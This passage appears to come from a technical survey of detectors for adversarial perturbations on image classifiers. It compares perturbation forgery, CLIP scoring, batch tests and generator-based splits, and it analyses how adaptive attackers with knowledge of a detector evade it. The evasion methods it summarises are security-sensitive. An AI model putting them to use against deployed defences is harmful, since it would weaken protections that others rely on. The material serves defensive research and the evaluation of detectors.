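| Mahalanobis | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.850 | 0.9999 |

The improvement may not come from the residual alone, because the residual versions also used a different network to extract features, and the attacks on them targeted that network. After training on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, the residual versions had an AUROC between 0.951 and 0.993 on four attacks not used in training. All four compute the perturbation from gradients, as FGSM does.

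### Perturbation Forgery

More recent detectors do without a clean estimate. In 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, trained a network on artificial perturbations instead of a collection of real attacks:

1. Compute FGSM perturbations for 1,000 images, and estimate their mean and covariance.
2. For each training batch, change the mean and covariance by random amounts.
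3. Draw perturbations from a Gaussian distribution with these values.
4. Keep each perturbation only at sharp edges within the parts of the image that matter most, and set the rest to zero.
5. Add the results to half the clean images in the batch, and train the network to tell the two halves apart.

The random changes are meant to produce perturbations similar to those of attacks the network has never seen. Wang and colleagues support this with a theorem that the distributions of all attacks under the same norm lie within some distance of one another, but the theorem is weak because it doesn't require that distance to be small. The theory also treats perturbations as Gaussian, whereas FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε or −ε. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

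In the main tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. The budget was 4/255, except for attacks without a fixed budget. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet, for the attacks PGD, M3D (which uses a GAN) and Diff-PGD (which uses a diffusion model).

| Detector | PGD | M3D | Diff-PGD | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.975 | – | – | 1.80 |
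| LiBRe (Bayesian network) | 0.955 | – | – | 2.56 |
| SPAD (trained on altered clean images) | 0.985 | 0.898 | 0.888 | 4.56 |
| EPSAD (diffusion model) | 0.999 | 0.727 | 0.151 | 396.81 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 4.85 |

EPSAD was slightly better on PGD but took about 80 times as long. Its AUROC of 0.151 on Diff-PGD is far below chance, so it usually scored the attacked image as less suspicious than a clean one. This is probably because Diff-PGD uses a diffusion model to make its images look natural, and EPSAD uses a diffusion model to measure how natural they look. An explicit split that generates its clean part with a diffusion model could have the same weakness, since the attack would resemble a change in the clean image.

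Perturbation Forgery has no attack component, but it assumes that some attacks are sparse in pixels. Without the step that keeps only sharp edges, AUROC fell to 0.555 on Diff-PGD but stayed at 0.987 on CDA, a GAN attack whose perturbations are spread more evenly over the image. On local changes to faces (adversarial stickers, glasses and masks), the full method reached an AUROC of 0.9999.

### Asking CLIP whether an image looks altered

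CLIP is a model trained on pairs of images and captions to turn both into vectors that can be compared. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare a suspect image with ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten similarities into one score. The score's weights are the direction in which the standardised similarities of 200 clean images vary most.

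The detector needs no access to the classifier, and fitting the weights needs no attacked images, but Krakover and colleagues did use attacks when choosing the design. They picked the captions by hand based on their performance on validation data, where the obvious caption "A noisy image" failed. They also chose the method of combining similarities by testing it on attacked images. For DeiT-Small, the validation results are identical to the main test results, so those figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

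The next table gives AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM and PGD used a budget of 8/255, while Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool each search for a small perturbation. The last two columns are averages over seven attacks.

| Classifier under attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | CLIP average | Wavelet noise estimate, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.925 | 0.784 |
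| ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.933 | 0.783 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.925 | 0.762 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.850 | 0.729 |

Detection was much weaker for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues found that perturbations from these two attacks follow the edges of the image, whereas those from the other attacks look more like noise. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool perturbations are also smaller, which could explain part of the difference in detection. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a Mahalanobis detector tuned separately for each attack averaged higher, at 0.889, although it was tested on only six of the seven attacks.

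### Testing a batch of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a reference set of clean images. It does not decide whether a single image is an attack. The test uses the classifier's internal features and combines two measurements.

The first measurement is how widely the features spread. The spread of a set of images is 1 minus the average similarity between the features of two different images, where identical features have a similarity of 1. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the statistic is their squared difference, 0.04. The second measurement adds random noise to each image several times and records how its features vary. Attacked images often lie near a boundary between classes, so their features may react to noise differently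 from those of clean images.

To set the threshold, the test pools the two sets and repeatedly divides them at random into new sets of the original sizes. If every image is clean, the real division is statistically no different from a random one, so flagging a batch only when its statistic is among the highest 5% keeps the false alarm rate per batch at or below 5%. This guarantee holds only if the reference images represent normal traffic, because a harmless change in the incoming images can also change their features.

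On CIFAR-10 with a PGD budget of 4/255, USAD detected essentially every batch of ten attacked images. The best test that compares average features detected 75%, and SAMMD, an earlier detector of adversarial batches, detected 29%. The table shows results for batches of 50 in which only some of the images were attacked.

| Attacked images in the batch | SAMMD | USAD | Feature spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|
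| 50 | 82.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 34.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 19.6% | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 (false alarms) | 4.0% | 3.8% | 6.0% |

USAD, which combines the two measurements, did worse than feature spread alone when only a minority of the images in a batch were attacked. The second measurement detected only 6.6% of batches with ten attacked images, so it added mostly noise.

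USAD is better suited to a burst of attacks than to a single attacked image in ordinary traffic. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of batches of 50 contain none, and nearly all the others contain only one. This sparsity within a batch is different from sparsity in pixels. Zhou and colleagues also tested ℓ0 and ℓ1 attacks, which limit the number of altered pixel values and their total change, respectively, but USAD is not based on any assumption about which pixels an attacker alters.

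### Comparing the families

The figures for different methods come from different images, budgets and attacks, so they can't show which method is best. The next table instead compares what each method needs and returns.

| Method | Example attacks needed | Tests on unseen attacks | Work per image | Output besides the alarm or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split with an attack dictionary | Stored attacks of each type | Attack typing only, for related gradient attacks | Repeated gradient steps | Clean image, attack estimate and attack type |
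| Split with a sparse pixel term | None | No flagging results | Repeated gradient steps | Clean image and altered pixels |
| Wavelet residual | Patches | Stronger patches and single pixels | One denoising and a small network | Residual |
| REDRL | Five kinds of attack | None | Two networks | Clean image, residual and attack type |
| Class-disentangling autoencoder | Attacks to train the detectors | Four gradient attacks | Autoencoder and feature network | Residual that includes class content |
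| Perturbation Forgery | FGSM only | Gradient, generative and physical attacks | One network, about 0.05 seconds | None |
| CLIP | None for fitting, some for design choices | Seven attacks on four classifiers | One network, about 0.009 seconds | Similarity to each caption |
| USAD | None | Several attacks, tested in batches | Several noisy copies through the classifier | Ranking of images within the batch |

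An attack dictionary has no clear advantage in the first three columns. It needs examples of every type of attack it should represent, whereas Perturbation Forgery starts from one type. It also has to solve an optimisation problem for each image, while most of the trained detectors need only a pass through one or two networks. We don't know whether it would detect more attacks, because none of these papers compares its detector with an explicit split. Most of the published rates are also for attackers who ignore the detector, and informed attackers are a harder test.

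An explicit split returns more than a score. REDRL also returns a clean image and an attack type, but it puts everything its reconstruction misses into one residual. With an attack dictionary, a person could tell that the clean model had failed if a large part of the image was explained by neither the model nor the dictionary, which they could not tell from a single high score.

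## How the generator's fit to clean images limits detection

The generator's errors end up in the residual along with the attack, so detection depends on how large those errors are and how closely they resemble an attack.

### The parts of a residual

Let z° be the code whose image G(z°) lies closest to the clean image x, and let ẑ be the code that the search returns for the suspect image x' = x + δ. Adding and subtracting G(z°) gives

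x' − G(ẑ) = δ + (x − G(z°)) + (G(z°) − G(ẑ))

The first term is the attack. The length of the second is the representation error, which no search can reduce because G(z°) is the closest image to x that the generator can make. The last term is the inversion error. Some of it arises when the search stops at a poor code, but even a perfect search can leave some, because it fits x' instead of x and the attack pulls ẑ away from z°.

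The flat grey generator of five pixels shows this pull. When an attacker changes (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) to (2, 2, 2, 2, 5), the representation error is zero, since the generator can make the clean image exactly. Least squares nevertheless returns a brightness of 2.6, and the residual is

(0, 0, 0, 0, 3) + (−0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) = (−0.6, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6, 2.4)

A better generator reduces the representation error, and a more thorough search reduces the error from missing the generator's best fit. Limiting how far the perturbation shifts the generated image requires a robust loss or an explicit attack component.

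The search can take a lot of computation. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Thaker and colleagues (2023) ran 100 rounds of plain inversion from each of ten random codes, kept the best result, and then ran 500 rounds of the joint algorithm. For CIFAR-10, their appendix describes 10,000 random starts and 3,000 rounds of plain inversion. The CIFAR-10 search usually ended at an image of the right class even when it started from a wrong one. This is encouraging for repair, but the difference between an image of the right class and x can still be much larger than the attack.

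### How large the errors can be

The next table converts the attack budgets from that paper into ℓ2 lengths, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker uses the whole budget. The last column gives the root-mean-square generator error per pixel value that would have the same length.

| Attack | Budget | ℓ2 length of δ | Equally long generator error, per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | up to 8.4 | 0.3 |
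| MNIST, ℓ2 | 2 | 2 | 0.07 |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 10 | 0.36 to 3.2 | 0.013 to 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.03 | up to 1.66 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 12 | 0.22 to 3.5 | 0.004 to 0.06 |

An ℓ∞ attack that changes all n values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√n, which is 0.3 × 28 for MNIST and 0.03 × 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The actual length is often smaller, especially on MNIST, because a black pixel can't get darker. For a given total change, an ℓ1 attack is shortest if it spreads the change evenly and longest if it changes a few values by the full range of 1.

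Suppose the generator is off by 0.05 per value, or about 13 of the 255 grey levels. This figure is illustrative because Thaker and colleagues don't report their generators' errors. The error then has length 1.4 on MNIST and 2.77 on CIFAR-10. If the attack is perpendicular to the error, their squared lengths add, so the ℓ∞ attack lengthens the MNIST residual from 1.4 to 8.5, but the CIFAR-10 residual only from 2.77 to 3.23, or by 17%.

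Some clean images are harder to reproduce than others, and a 17% increase is hard to distinguish from that variation. If the generator's error on CIFAR-10 follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the threshold that flags 1% of clean images is 4.06, and only about 5% of the attacked images exceed it. With the same relative spread on MNIST, the detector would catch every attack of full length.

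The ℓ2 budget of 0.05 for CIFAR-10 looks oddly small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values changes each by about 0.0009, less than a quarter of one grey level. Yet the network misclassified all 100 attacked images. The appendix repeats the budget but gives no pixel scale. The usual alternatives wouldn't explain the figure, because on a scale from −1 to 1, or after dividing by the standard deviation of the pixels, a length of 0.05 is an even smaller change in the original image.

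Another possibility is that the ℓ2 budget of 0.05 is a typo for 0.5. The appendix also gives a step size of 0.05, so a single step could use up the whole budget, whereas the ℓ∞ attack's budget is ten times its step size. A budget of 0.5 would give the ℓ2 attack the same ratio and match the ℓ2 budget commonly used for CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't confirm this, so its ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10 are hard to compare with those of other papers.

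### What an attack dictionary can filter out

An attack dictionary doesn't need the whole generator error to be small. It needs the error to be small in the directions that a block of stored attacks can represent. A block of 200 columns spans at most 200 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. If the generator's error were spread evenly over all directions, the block would capture 200/3,072 of its squared length, or 6.5%. Its length within the block would be

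2.77 × √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.71

An attack that lies entirely in the block keeps its full length of 1.66, which is more than twice the length of the generator's error within the block. Outside the dictionary, the attack was shorter than the generator's error. The block would explain about 31% of the squared residual of an attacked image, compared with 6.5% for a clean one.

The method has to pick the best of 30 blocks, which captures more of a clean image's error than an average block does. If the blocks pointed in unrelated directions, this selection would raise 0.71 to only about 0.77. Using all the blocks at once without a penalty would remove the advantage, because 6,000 columns can usually reproduce any residual of 3,072 values.

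A new attack will not lie entirely in the right block, but the block only needs to represent about 18% of the attack's squared length for the captured part of the attack to be at least as long as the captured generator error. That is nearly three times the share expected for a random direction. The dictionary helps less on MNIST, where 200 columns can span a quarter of the space and capture half the length of an evenly spread error.

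These figures are illustrative, and the assumption of evenly spread errors is the weakest part of the calculation. Generators tend to make errors at edges and in fine texture, where attacks often change the image too. If half the squared generator error lay in the block's span, the error's component in that span would have length 1.96, again more than the attack's 1.66. Projecting the residuals of held-out clean images onto each attack block, right and wrong, would be more informative about a detector than the average pixel error.

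### A recovery bound with separate error terms

Joundi, Traonmilin and Aujol (2025), in *From sparse recovery to plug-and-play priors*, prove a bound that also keeps different sources of error apart. They study the recovery of an image from incomplete, noisy measurements. Their algorithm repeatedly projects its estimate onto a set of model images, often with a denoiser, and then moves the result towards the measurements. If the measurements are simply all the pixels of a suspect image, one round is

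xₖ₊₁ = (1 − μ)P(xₖ) + μx'

where P is the projection and the step size μ lies between 0 and 1.

The bound depends on a number β, which limits how far a projection can throw the estimate off. For every image v and every model image y, an ideal projection must satisfy

‖P(v) − y‖ ≤ β‖v − y‖

For a projection to the nearest model image, β is between 1 and 2. If (1 − μ)β is less than 1, the influence of the starting point dies out, and the remaining error is at most

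(μ‖δ‖ + (1 − μ)η)/q + (1 + μ/q)d, where q = 1 − (1 − μ)β

Here d is the model error, the distance between the clean image and its projection, and it corresponds to representation error. The number η is the largest gap between the denoiser in use and an ideal projection, which roughly corresponds to an imperfect inversion. The attack corresponds to measurement noise.

With μ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, q is 0.25 and the bound becomes

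2‖δ‖ + 2η + 3d

For the CIFAR-10 figures above, the bound is 11.6 even with η = 0. That is seven times the length of the attack, so the bound can't certify a split in this setting. The coefficient of ‖δ‖ is never below 1, so the bound is never smaller than ‖δ‖, which is the error from returning the suspect image unchanged. The theorem is more useful for compressed measurements, where no such trivial estimate exists. In detection too, removing one error leaves the others in place, and a larger β amplifies all of them.

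Joundi and colleagues also show how much an imperfect projection can matter. Applying an ideal projection twice gives the same image as applying it once, but an ordinary denoiser changes the image again. They doubled the resolution of 50 photographs of faces and kept the algorithm running after it had reached its best estimate. With an ordinary denoiser, the error rose on average to about 11 times its minimum within another 100 rounds. Training the denoiser with a penalty for changing the image on the second pass limited the rise to about 1.8 times the minimum, though the best estimates were slightly worse, at 33.3 decibels instead of 34.2. In practice nobody can tell when the estimate is at its best, because that requires the clean image.

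Sparse outliers can be arbitrarily large, and so can the noise term they produce in the bound. Joundi and colleagues solve this by ignoring the affected measurements, which removes their contribution to the noise term. But the method has to know where the outliers are, and the remaining measurements must still differ enough between model images to satisfy the condition on β. In their tests on faces, recovery broke down with more than about 2,000 outliers.

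Recovery is much easier when the method knows which pixels were altered. With the flat grey generator, the brightness can be read from a single untouched pixel, so the method can tolerate four altered pixels out of five if it knows which four. Without that knowledge, no method can guarantee recovery from more than two. Saturated camera pixels can be located by their maximum value, but an attacker has no reason to mark the altered pixels.

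### Attack typing with a better clean model

The two methods by Thaker and colleagues model the attack in the same way, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence that a better model of clean images helps to identify attacks. The table shows how often each method identified the correct norm, in percent.

| Data | Attack | Linear clean model | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 73.2 | 92.3 |
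| MNIST | ℓ2 | 46 | 63 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 36.6 | 95.8 |
| **MNIST** | **Average** | 51.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ | 30 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 | 55 | 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ1 | 15 | 48 |
| **Fashion-MNIST** | **Average** | 33.3 | 49.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 14 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 63 | 44 |
| **CIFAR-10** | **Average** | 37.7 | 56 |

The GAN raised the average on all three datasets and did better in eight of the nine individual comparisons. Thaker and colleagues explain that a more accurate clean estimate leaves the attack dictionary less unrelated error to fit, which is similar to what the residual formula implies. They support this explanation with pictures of the clean estimates rather than measurements of the error.

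The MNIST results fit this explanation well. The GAN hardly improved recognition of attacked digits, but it raised attack typing by 32 points. Errors in the clean estimate that are too small to affect recognition can still hide a faint perturbation. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the GAN improved recognition by 61 points and attack typing by only 18, so something other than gross errors in the clean estimate must be limiting attack typing on photographs.

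The exception is ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 63% to 44%. With 100 test images, a 19-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Thaker and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks to the attack dictionary, not the GAN. This is a conjecture, and the GAN's errors could have the same effect if they are larger than the attacks.

The starting figure of 63% may also be misleading. If a method ignores the image and picks each norm with a fixed probability, its accuracies on the three norms add up to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the linear model's accuracies add up to 113%, so it barely used the image, and its 63% could mostly reflect how often it answered "ℓ1" regardless of the attack. The GAN's accuracies add up to 169%. On Fashion-MNIST, the sums are exactly 100% for the linear model and 149% for the GAN.

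The same caution applies to the GAN's best result on CIFAR-10, 77% on ℓ2 attacks. If the budget really was 0.05, these were by far the faintest attacks in the test, and going by a size comparison, the method should have done worst on them. The method could be labelling images "ℓ2" whenever it finds little sign of an attack, which would give it a high score on faint ℓ2 attacks without recognising them. A table of the method's wrong answers would settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

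### Studies that vary the generator

The comparison above changes both the kind of clean model and the amount of training data. To isolate the effect of fit, an experimenter would save one GAN at several stages of training and measure its representation error on held-out clean images. They would then record true positive and false alarm rates at each stage, using the same attacks, dictionary and search throughout. No published study seems to have done this for an explicit split or for generator error. Samangouei and colleagues found that a longer search improved detection with Defense-GAN, but this changes the inversion error without changing the generator.

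The closest experiment is in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018). Their method, Cowboy, uses a GAN's discriminator to detect attacks, on the assumption that it scores attacked images as less real, and uses the generator to produce a cleaned image. They saved the GAN at different stages of training and tested the saved versions on FGSM attacks against a classifier of photographed house numbers.

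During training, the classifier recognised more of the cleaned images, although the improvement was uneven. Detection hardly changed. Even early in training, the discriminator gave attacked images lower scores on average than real ones.

This result doesn't show that a split would work with a poor generator, because a discriminator scores the suspect image directly. It doesn't have to reproduce the image, so representation error doesn't enter its score. The evidence on detection is also thin, because Santhanam and Grnarova compare average scores and report no false alarm rate. Two groups can have different averages and still overlap so much that any useful threshold misses most attacks.

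*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used images generated by a diffusion model as extra training data for a classifier, and varied the diffusion model's quality by changing the number of sampling steps. It measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID went with higher classifier accuracy on both clean and attacked images. But the method did not reconstruct or flag suspect images.

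FID would also be a poor guide to a detector's performance, because it measures how closely the generated images resemble the real ones as a group, while detection depends on the generator matching each clean image. A generator could produce convincing ships and still be unable to reproduce the ship in the suspect photograph.

### Generators that can reproduce the attack

Reducing representation error helps only as long as the generator can't reproduce the attack as well. Suppose that some clean images in the five-pixel example have faint stripes, and a designer extends the generator to draw them:

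G(z₁, z₂) = z₁·(1, 1, 1, 1, 1) + z₂·(1, −1, 1, −1, 1)

The FGSM image (2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1) is now exactly G(2, 0.1), so the residual and the attack component are both zero. The clean estimate is identical to the suspect image, so the label doesn't change. With the simpler generator, the label change detected this attack.

A penalty on unusual codes can restore part of the signal. If the fit minimises half the squared error plus 2.4z₂², then z₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and half of the stripes' strength returns to the residual. However, a clean image with natural stripes of the same strength leaves the same residual, because the penalty can reflect only how common stripes are among clean images.

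A linear generator with a longer code absorbs more of a random perturbation. With d independent numbers in the code and n pixel values in the image, a least-squares fit absorbs d/n of the perturbation's squared length on average. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so a code of 100 numbers absorbs about 3% and a code of 3,072 numbers absorbs everything. Neural generators aren't linear and attacks aren't random, but if the code is as long as the image, its length alone doesn't stop the generator from reproducing the attack.

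This problem arises in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Optimising a GAN's short code often gave blurred or unclear images, so they used a consistency model instead, a relative of diffusion models that turns noise into an image in a single step. Its code is the starting noise, which is as large as the image. Gradient descent adjusts the code until the output matches the suspect image in pixel values and local structure.

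Too many steps make the generator's output fit the perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the output can become identical to the attacked image. They also analyse a simplified case in which clean images follow a Gaussian distribution. In that case, the mean difference between the codes traced back from a clean image and its attacked version is a multiple of δ, so the code can encode the attack.

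One remedy is to optimise several codes for the same image and penalise them if their mean and variance differ from those of the noise the model normally starts from. This keeps the codes typical as a group, but each one can still contain a small pattern that barely changes the penalty. The method also stops after a fixed number of steps, 200 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on a subset of ImageNet. After this process, one classifier correctly classified 88.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

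Zhang and colleagues argue that fitting the suspect image also limits the distance to the clean one. The core of the argument is the triangle inequality:

‖G(z) − x‖₁ ≤ ‖G(z) − x'‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁

The inequality is correct, but it doesn't rule out the generator reproducing the attack. When G(z) equals x', the first term on the right is zero, and the clean estimate is wrong by exactly ‖δ‖₁. The residual is then zero, so a detector that relies on it would miss the attack. Only the penalty on the codes or early stopping could protect against this.

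Cowboy uses its discriminator for a similar purpose. When it cleans an image, it minimises

‖G(z) − x'‖²/2σ² − log D(G(z))

where D(G(z)) is the discriminator's probability that the clean estimate is a real image. A small σ favours an exact match, and a large one favours a realistic estimate. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM, the classifier was right 53% of the time after this cleaning and 42% after Defense-GAN, which has no such term. On MNIST the figures were 78% and 74%. Against a different gradient attack on MNIST, the basic iterative method, both defences failed almost completely, at 15% and 12%. A realistic clean estimate is evidently not always the right one.

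Thaker and colleagues also gave their generator more flexibility on CIFAR-10. The generator, StyleGAN-XL, normally converts the code into one style vector that controls all its layers, but they searched a larger space, called W+, in which each layer can have a different style vector. This makes it easier to match a given photograph, but also lets the generator make images that no ordinary code produces. It is unknown whether some of those images contain parts of the attack. A simple check would be to invert clean and attacked versions of the same image and compute how much of δ appears in the difference between the two clean estimates.

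### False alarms on rare clean images

A generator's average error hides large differences between images. The generator learns common content best, so an unusual but untouched image can leave a residual as large as an attack's. The earlier five-pixel image with a real bright spot is one example. If its spot is slightly brighter, as in (2, 2, 2, 2, 3), the Huber fit with λ = 0.4 gives an attack component of 0.5 in the last pixel.

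An attacker who adds 1 to the last pixel of (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) produces the same image, (2, 2, 2, 2, 3). Raising λ to 0.8 would therefore prevent the false alarm but also make the detector miss that attack.

We can use an attack dictionary to distinguish the spot from other kinds of attack, but the size of the attack component isn't enough. Suppose the dictionary's only column is the FGSM pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), and fitting it carries no penalty.

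| Input | Weight of the attack pattern | Share of the squared residual it explains |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM attack: (2.1, 1.9, 2.1, 1.9, 2.1) | 0.10 | 100% |
| Clean: (2.2, 1.9, 2, 2.1, 1.8) | 0 | 0% |
| Clean, with a bright spot: (2, 2, 2, 2, 3) | 0.17 | 17% |

The clean image with the spot gets a larger weight than the attack, even though the dictionary contains the exact attack pattern, because the spot overlaps with that pattern and is much larger than the attack. The explained share separates the two, as the cosine with this pattern did earlier. With a real generator, the margin would be narrower. In the CIFAR-10 calculation, the correct block explained at most about 31% of an attacked image's squared residual, since the generator's own error made up most of the rest.

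Santhanam and Grnarova found a related problem in their discriminator, which gave low scores to some real CIFAR-10 images. Many of these images contained patches or looked unnatural. A threshold low enough to accept them would also accept any attacked images with similar scores.

A limit on the overall false alarm rate doesn't protect unusual clean images, because it applies to the average over all clean images. If 2% of clean images are unusual and all the false alarms fall on them, a detector with an overall rate of 1% flags half of them. A designer would have to measure the rate separately for each kind of image that matters, with enough held-out examples of each. Adding unusual images to the generator's training data could reduce these false alarms, as long as the generator doesn't also learn to produce the patterns that attackers use.

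## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the detection rates so far were measured against attackers who computed δ to fool the classifier and ignored the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a δ that changes the label and keeps the detector's score below its threshold.

### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge:

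- A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier and is unaware of any detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters. For a split, these are the generator's weights, the attack dictionary, the penalty λ and the alarm threshold.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor its exact training data.

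A defender would find it hard to keep a split secret. Thaker and colleagues used pretrained generators in 2023, and an attacker with similar training images could compute a similar dictionary by running the same standard attacks. The random starting codes of each inversion are the only part that an attacker with perfect knowledge would not know.

### Two gaps in a split

The detector can miss an attack that the generator can produce. For example, the flat grey generator can produce any uniform change in brightness. The five-pixel classifier from earlier labels an image "B" if the sum of the first, third and fifth pixels minus the sum of the other two is more than 2.3. Raising every pixel of (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) by 0.4 brings this total to 2.4 and changes the label from "A" to "B", and purification doesn't correct it. Adding this pattern to the attack dictionary wouldn't help, because the same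 image would then have two equally good splits.

An attack can also go undetected because it resembles nothing in the attack model. Suppose the dictionary holds only the FGSM pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), and the attacker raises the last pixel by 0.4. The total is again 2.4. The residual resembles the stored pattern no more closely than the residual from the earlier one-pixel attack did, and its length is only 0.36, close to the 0.32 of an ordinary clean image. A designer could have the detector flag any image with a large unexplained part, but that part also contains the generator's errors, so this would cause more false alarms.

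### The cost of staying close to clean images

The best argument for the defenders is that evading the detector forces the attacker to accept a weaker attack or make a larger change, because the changes that do the most damage to a classifier usually look unlike clean images. In the five-pixel example, the FGSM pattern changes the label once it alters each pixel by more than 0.06, while a uniform change has to exceed 0.3, five times as much. With a limit of 0.1 per pixel, the attacker can't both fool the classifier and stay within the generator's range.

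A rough calculation for CIFAR-10 gives a similar factor. Near any one image, a generator with a code of 100 numbers can vary its output in at most 100 of the 3,072 dimensions. If the loss gradient pointed in a random direction, about 18% of its length would lie in those dimensions. An attack confined to them would need an ℓ2 length about 5.5 times as large as an unrestricted attack to have the same first-order effect on the loss.

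The true factor is probably smaller. A classifier has to respond to the differences between ships and frogs, and a good generator can produce those differences, so the gradient is unlikely to be random relative to the generator. The factor also shrinks as the generator becomes more flexible. Even a fivefold increase protects the classifier only if it is more than the attacker can manage.

### Ten detectors in 2017

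Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. For each one, they looked for the smallest perturbation that would both fool the classifier and evade the detector, rather than fixing a maximum perturbation size. Three of the detectors used a second neural network, three used PCA, two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the classifier. None of the ten estimated an attack component.

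An attacker with perfect knowledge could evade all ten detectors. Five did not make the attack any harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made it considerably harder, but only on simple images. Even against a zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, because the original tests had used weaker attacks. The table shows four of the ten on MNIST.

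| Detector | Attacks detected, zero knowledge | Average ℓ2 length of attacks, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 |
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Random dropout of network units | 75% | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | – | 3.81 |

The two detectors with the highest detection rates in the middle column added the least protection. Attackers with perfect knowledge beat both every time, using perturbations only 10% to 13% longer than before.

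On CIFAR-10, kernel density did not work as a detector. In 80% of cases, the attacked image scored as more typical of clean data than the original. Random dropout did best. It raised the perturbation length needed for evasion about fivefold, to 1.1, but the perturbations were still invisible.

Tests of dropout also showed that an evaluation can easily overstate how well a detector works. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. A second attack, better suited to a randomised detector, succeeded 98% of the time. Attacks also worked with limited knowledge of the network. Those prepared on a separately trained copy of the MNIST network worked on the original 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the perturbations were 15% longer.

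### Misleading gradients in 2018

Defences that run a generator many times are also hard to evaluate, because their gradients can make ordinary gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) named this property "obfuscated gradients" and circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three causes: operations whose gradient is missing or incorrect, randomness, and long chains of network evaluations, which can make gradients explode or vanish.

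Defense-GAN is prone to the last two because it starts from random codes and runs a long descent, and BSD-GAN makes the chain of computation even longer. A simple gradient attack on either method could therefore fail because the gradient is unusable, not because the split is sound. An evaluation would have to rule this out before treating the failure as evidence for the defence.

### Detection and robust classification

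Researchers have often assumed that detecting an attack is much easier than classifying the attacked image correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two are closely related. Suppose that a classifier with a detector labels a clean image x correctly, and that for every image within distance ε of x it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. The following procedure then classifies correctly every image x' within ε/2 of x:

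1. Run the detector on x'. If there is no alarm, return the label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of x' for one that raises none, and return its label.

The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x' and raises no alarm. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is correct. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to distance ε/2 yields a detector robust to distance ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect k errors can correct about half as many.

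The search in the second step is far too slow for real networks, so the result is mainly useful for checking whether claims about a detector are plausible. One paper reported that its CIFAR-10 detector had 75% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of length 2.9, counting alarms on attacked images as successes. This implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, the reported accuracy implied a classifier far better than the state of the art. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

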